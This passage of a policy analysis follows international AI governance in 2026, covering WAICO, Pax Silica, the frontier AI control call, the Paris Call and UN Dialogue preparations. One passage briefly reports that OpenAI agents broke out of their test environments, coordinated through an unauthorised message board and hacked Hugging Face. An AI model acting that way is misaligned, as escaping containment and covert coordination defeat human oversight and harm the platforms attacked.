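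Tanner and colleagues report that experts at the Brookings meeting in July saw few African participants and considered WAICO more an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments. More than a third of WAICO's founders are African, which is hard to reconcile with the first criticism. The second is fairer, but WAICO is a permanent organisation that can add staff and programmes later, and the Dialogue has no regular budget of its own.

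WAICO could affect the coherence of AI rules mainly by helping countries write their first ones. In Geneva, Indonesia asked for "capacity before compliance". If WAICO provided that capacity, the resulting laws might follow Chinese practice, and the EU would later have to make its own system work with them. A country with an AI law and trained officials would still be easier to work with than one with neither.

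Guterres did not treat WAICO as a competitor to the UN. He attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023.

### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Its members sign a non-binding declaration. Ten members, including the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands, joined around a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Finland and Sweden were already members, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times that relays a Euronews report. The EU and at least five of its member states are therefore members.

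According to the same account, France described Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe" and thought it contradicted the EU's policy of depending less on foreign technology suppliers.

In July the State Department invited applications for three Pax Silica projects, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, to speed up and track shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals. A pilot will start with Panama's ports and customs authorities. But several experts at the Brookings meeting questioned what the partnership offers without a public plan. They said many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to the most advanced US models, after the US government delayed the release of one such model, Anthropic's Fable 5.

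The EU joined Pax Silica less than three months after warning against further fragmentation. Pax Silica deals with supply chains, not AI rules, so it does not duplicate the Dialogue's work. Membership may still make the EU's task at the UN harder, because some of the governments it has to persuade will see the EU as aligned with the United States.

The two camps overlap. Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO within a month, and Brazil, a founder of WAICO, took part in the G7's discussions in June as a guest of France. Still, the experts feared that the two groupings would encourage governments to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs, and that the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents. Such a split would fragment the rules, and a company that sells agents in both markets might have to build two versions.

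The UN system was also adding forums. Four days before the Dialogue opened, ITU, one of its organisers, helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission. The commission has about 44 members, including heads of state and government and technology executives.

### The September call and the high-level week

On 21 September, just before the annual leaders' speeches at the General Assembly, a group of governments published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wanted mandatory testing before companies release a model, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They also called on governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene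 states when models reach certain levels of capability.

According to news reports, 21 countries signed the call, but the list on the Finnish president's website has 21 national leaders from 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, may have counted Finland twice, or another country may have joined by the next day, since the call was open to more. The signatories included Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026).

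Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, together with the leaders of eight EU members: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Her signature is awkward for the EU's April position, because a new institution would add another body to a crowded field unless it took over work from others. The signatories softened the idea by using the word "explore" and putting existing mechanisms first, but they did not say which mechanisms they meant or mention the Dialogue or the Scientific Panel.

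According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements that week, up from five statements four years earlier. Recent accidents explain some of the interest. The Scientific Panel had just published a brief on how AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief was a good example of the rapid assessments between yearly reports that the EU had asked the Panel about in June.

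On 23 September, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

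The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States nevertheless made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, which the Center lists among the week's main developments. In July, Brookings experts had doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two countries first cooperated on a specific issue. The deal met that condition, but the other 191 UN members had no part in it.

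### The Paris Call

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 government leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, at a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies signed at first, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

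The signatories made three main commitments. They will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, "building on existing frameworks", and publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They accept that everyone involved in AI is accountable according to their role, and developers promise to have ways to shut down their models. They will also share information about serious incidents and align how they classify them. Many of the promises are qualified. For example, developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration sets no common limit on how much risk is acceptable, and the French safety centre CeSIA complained that it lacks force.

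The substance of the Paris Call fits the EU's position well, especially the EU's requests in May for shared evaluation methods and outside checks. A standard format for test results would also help regulators in countries that did not sign. The signatories gave a role to the existing international network of AI institutes instead of setting up a new one.

The choice of forum is harder to reconcile with what the EU asked for in April. The signatories named five earlier efforts as groundwork, including the Hiroshima Process, the Security Council meeting and the September call. They did not mention the Dialogue or the Scientific Panel, although France, Finland and the Netherlands are EU members and the EU had described the Dialogue as the place to make such initiatives coherent. France broke no promise, because the EU never asked its members to stop starting initiatives elsewhere. But the signatories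 could easily have acted on the EU's request by adding a sentence that committed them to present their evaluation framework in New York in May.

There is a good argument for starting outside the UN. The companies that build many of the most advanced models could sign the Paris Call without waiting for 193 governments to agree, and they did. A small group can try out a reporting format and correct its mistakes before others adopt it. The drawback, which developing countries know from the OECD and the G7, is that others have already made the main choices by the time the format reaches them. Sierra Leone was the only African country on the Dutch list.

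### A framework within a year

Two weeks later, on 23 November, Guterres urged UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. Speaking in Barbados at the close of a special summit on AI safety, he said countries needed a shared understanding of new risks, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)).

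The Barbados summit's declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, so that every country would have some computing power. The summit treated capacity and safety as parts of one programme, which may be the easiest way to win support for common safety rules from countries that build little AI.

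On 24 November Guterres told the Security Council that "we must use" the Dialogue and the Panel "to build effective cooperation" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). By this he meant common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of evaluating and verifying risks. The EU had proposed something similar in May, and in September von der Leyen had endorsed common standards, independent evaluation and shared incident reports. Guterres also gave the Dialogue a central place, which the September and November declarations had not done.

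The Dialogue cannot adopt a framework, and its mandate covers only non-military AI. Guterres's remarks to the Security Council also covered AI on the battlefield, so part of what he wants regulated would need another forum in any case.

The US position is a bigger obstacle. Kratsios had rejected a drift towards global governance two months earlier. In September President Trump also brought together leading executives, who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The United States was willing to talk, as Bessent's presence in Paris and the deal with China show, but it preferred voluntary promises and small groups to independent international oversight.

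### More forums with similar agendas

| Grouping | Date | Form | Countries | EU participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | Launched December 2025, enlarged June 2026 | Non-binding declaration | 24 signatories, counting the EU | The EU and at least five members |
| WAICO | 16 July 2026 | Treaty that creates an organisation | 29 | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | Joint statement | 20 on the first list | Commission president and leaders of eight members |
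| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | Declaration signed with companies | 9 by 10 November | Finland, France and the Netherlands |

Forums became more fragmented between July and December. No one closed or merged an existing forum to make room for the new ones. EU members also joined different forums, and on the published lists only Finland and the Netherlands belong to all three groupings in which the EU or its members take part.

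However, Bengio, Altman, the signatories of both declarations and Guterres all asked for better sharing of information about AI incidents, and the United States and China made a deal on the same subject. The Paris signatories cited the September call, which suggests that the organisers at least read each other's texts. Agreement on the need to share information is useful, but it could also lead to more fragmentation. If the Paris group, the US-China channel and the EU's regulators each invent their own categories of incident, a company whose agent escapes its test environment may have to describe the event in three different ways. The EU's request for coherence has a practical use because nobody has yet settled on a format, and a format is easiest to change before people start using it.

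### The new Co-Chairs

On 16 October, more than three months after the Geneva meeting, the President of the General Assembly appointed two UN ambassadors, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea, as Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue. In May the EU had hoped that thematic groups would work throughout the interval between the two meetings, but much of that time had passed before anyone was in charge of the second meeting.

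The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) sets out what is still undecided, including the roadmap, the themes and how consultations will run. The Co-Chairs could help the EU by making interoperability a separate theme, instead of pairing it with safety as in 2026. They could also invite WAICO and the Paris signatories to explain, in the same session, how their AI governance plans fit together. One expert at the Brookings meeting compared this role to an orchestra conductor's, which is to coordinate existing players and not to write new music.

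Korea seems to have some sympathy for the EU's views, since it joined the EU's February statement supporting the Scientific Panel. But it also belongs to Pax Silica, so Cha will have to convince WAICO's members that the process is neutral. Saint Kitts and Nevis is one of the UN's smallest members, so Williams may have little enthusiasm for the EU's proposed four working groups and regular consultations.

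### New York in May and the review in September

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology for development, according to the UN's website for the Dialogue. Most governments have diplomats in New York all year, so poorer countries can attend more easily than they could in Geneva. But those diplomats are seldom specialists in testing AI. If the EU wants progress on audit methods, it will have to persuade governments either to send regulators as well or to have regulators do the work beforehand.

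The Panel's planned brief on governance instruments could also help, if it covers which audits find faults.

The main task for 2027 is to agree on common understandings about "priority areas" for international AI governance. That wording is weak enough that governments could declare interoperability a priority without changing any law or test. For a stronger result, they might agree that regulators should accept incident reports in one common format, whatever else their national laws require. Costa Rica included such reporting in its "minimal viable interoperability" proposal in Geneva, and after the events of the autumn it looks like the most promising subject for agreement. It doesn't require governments to copy each other's laws or decide which uses of AI are too risky.

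Even this could fail, because the first Co-Chairs found that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The United States could object to any text that looks like a step towards governance, and developing countries could refuse to discuss reporting duties unless they also get help building capacity. The EU could best answer the second objection by offering money or trained staff to regulators in poorer countries.

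The results will go to the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, four months after the Dialogue, where the Assembly can change the Dialogue's mandate. The EU could ask again for a mechanism to follow up agreed principles, or try to restore the task of fostering interoperability that negotiators removed in 2025. But reopening the mandate is risky, because governments that dislike the Dialogue could use the negotiation to weaken or end it. The Dialogue's future is already uncertain. Some experts at Brookings believed it had a mandate for only one more meeting, although the resolution sets no such limit.

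Guterres's deadline falls two months after the review opens, so the review would be a natural place to start work on his framework. He will not be there to press for it as Secretary-General. His term ends on 31 December 2026, and a successor should take office the next day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?* The Security Council held its tenth straw poll on the candidates on 30 November (People's Daily Online's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026)), and by 4 December it had still not agreed on one, as Arab News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported. The UN Charter has no procedure for a failure to agree, according to Massoud (2026), in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*

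The choice matters to the EU because the Secretary-General can keep AI on leaders' agendas and runs the secretariat that supports the Dialogue. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) expect Guterres's successor to carry on several projects he announced in Geneva, including a global fund for AI and a network for capacity-building. Michelle Bachelet, who joined other candidates at a town hall in July, was UN human rights chief when that office called for moratoria on high-risk AI in 2021. A Secretary-General with that record would probably support the EU's wish to base compatible rules on human rights law. But the United States and China can each veto a candidate, which may favour someone who has said less about regulating AI. A delay in the selection would not stop the preparations for May, since the President of the General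 Assembly appointed Williams and Cha.
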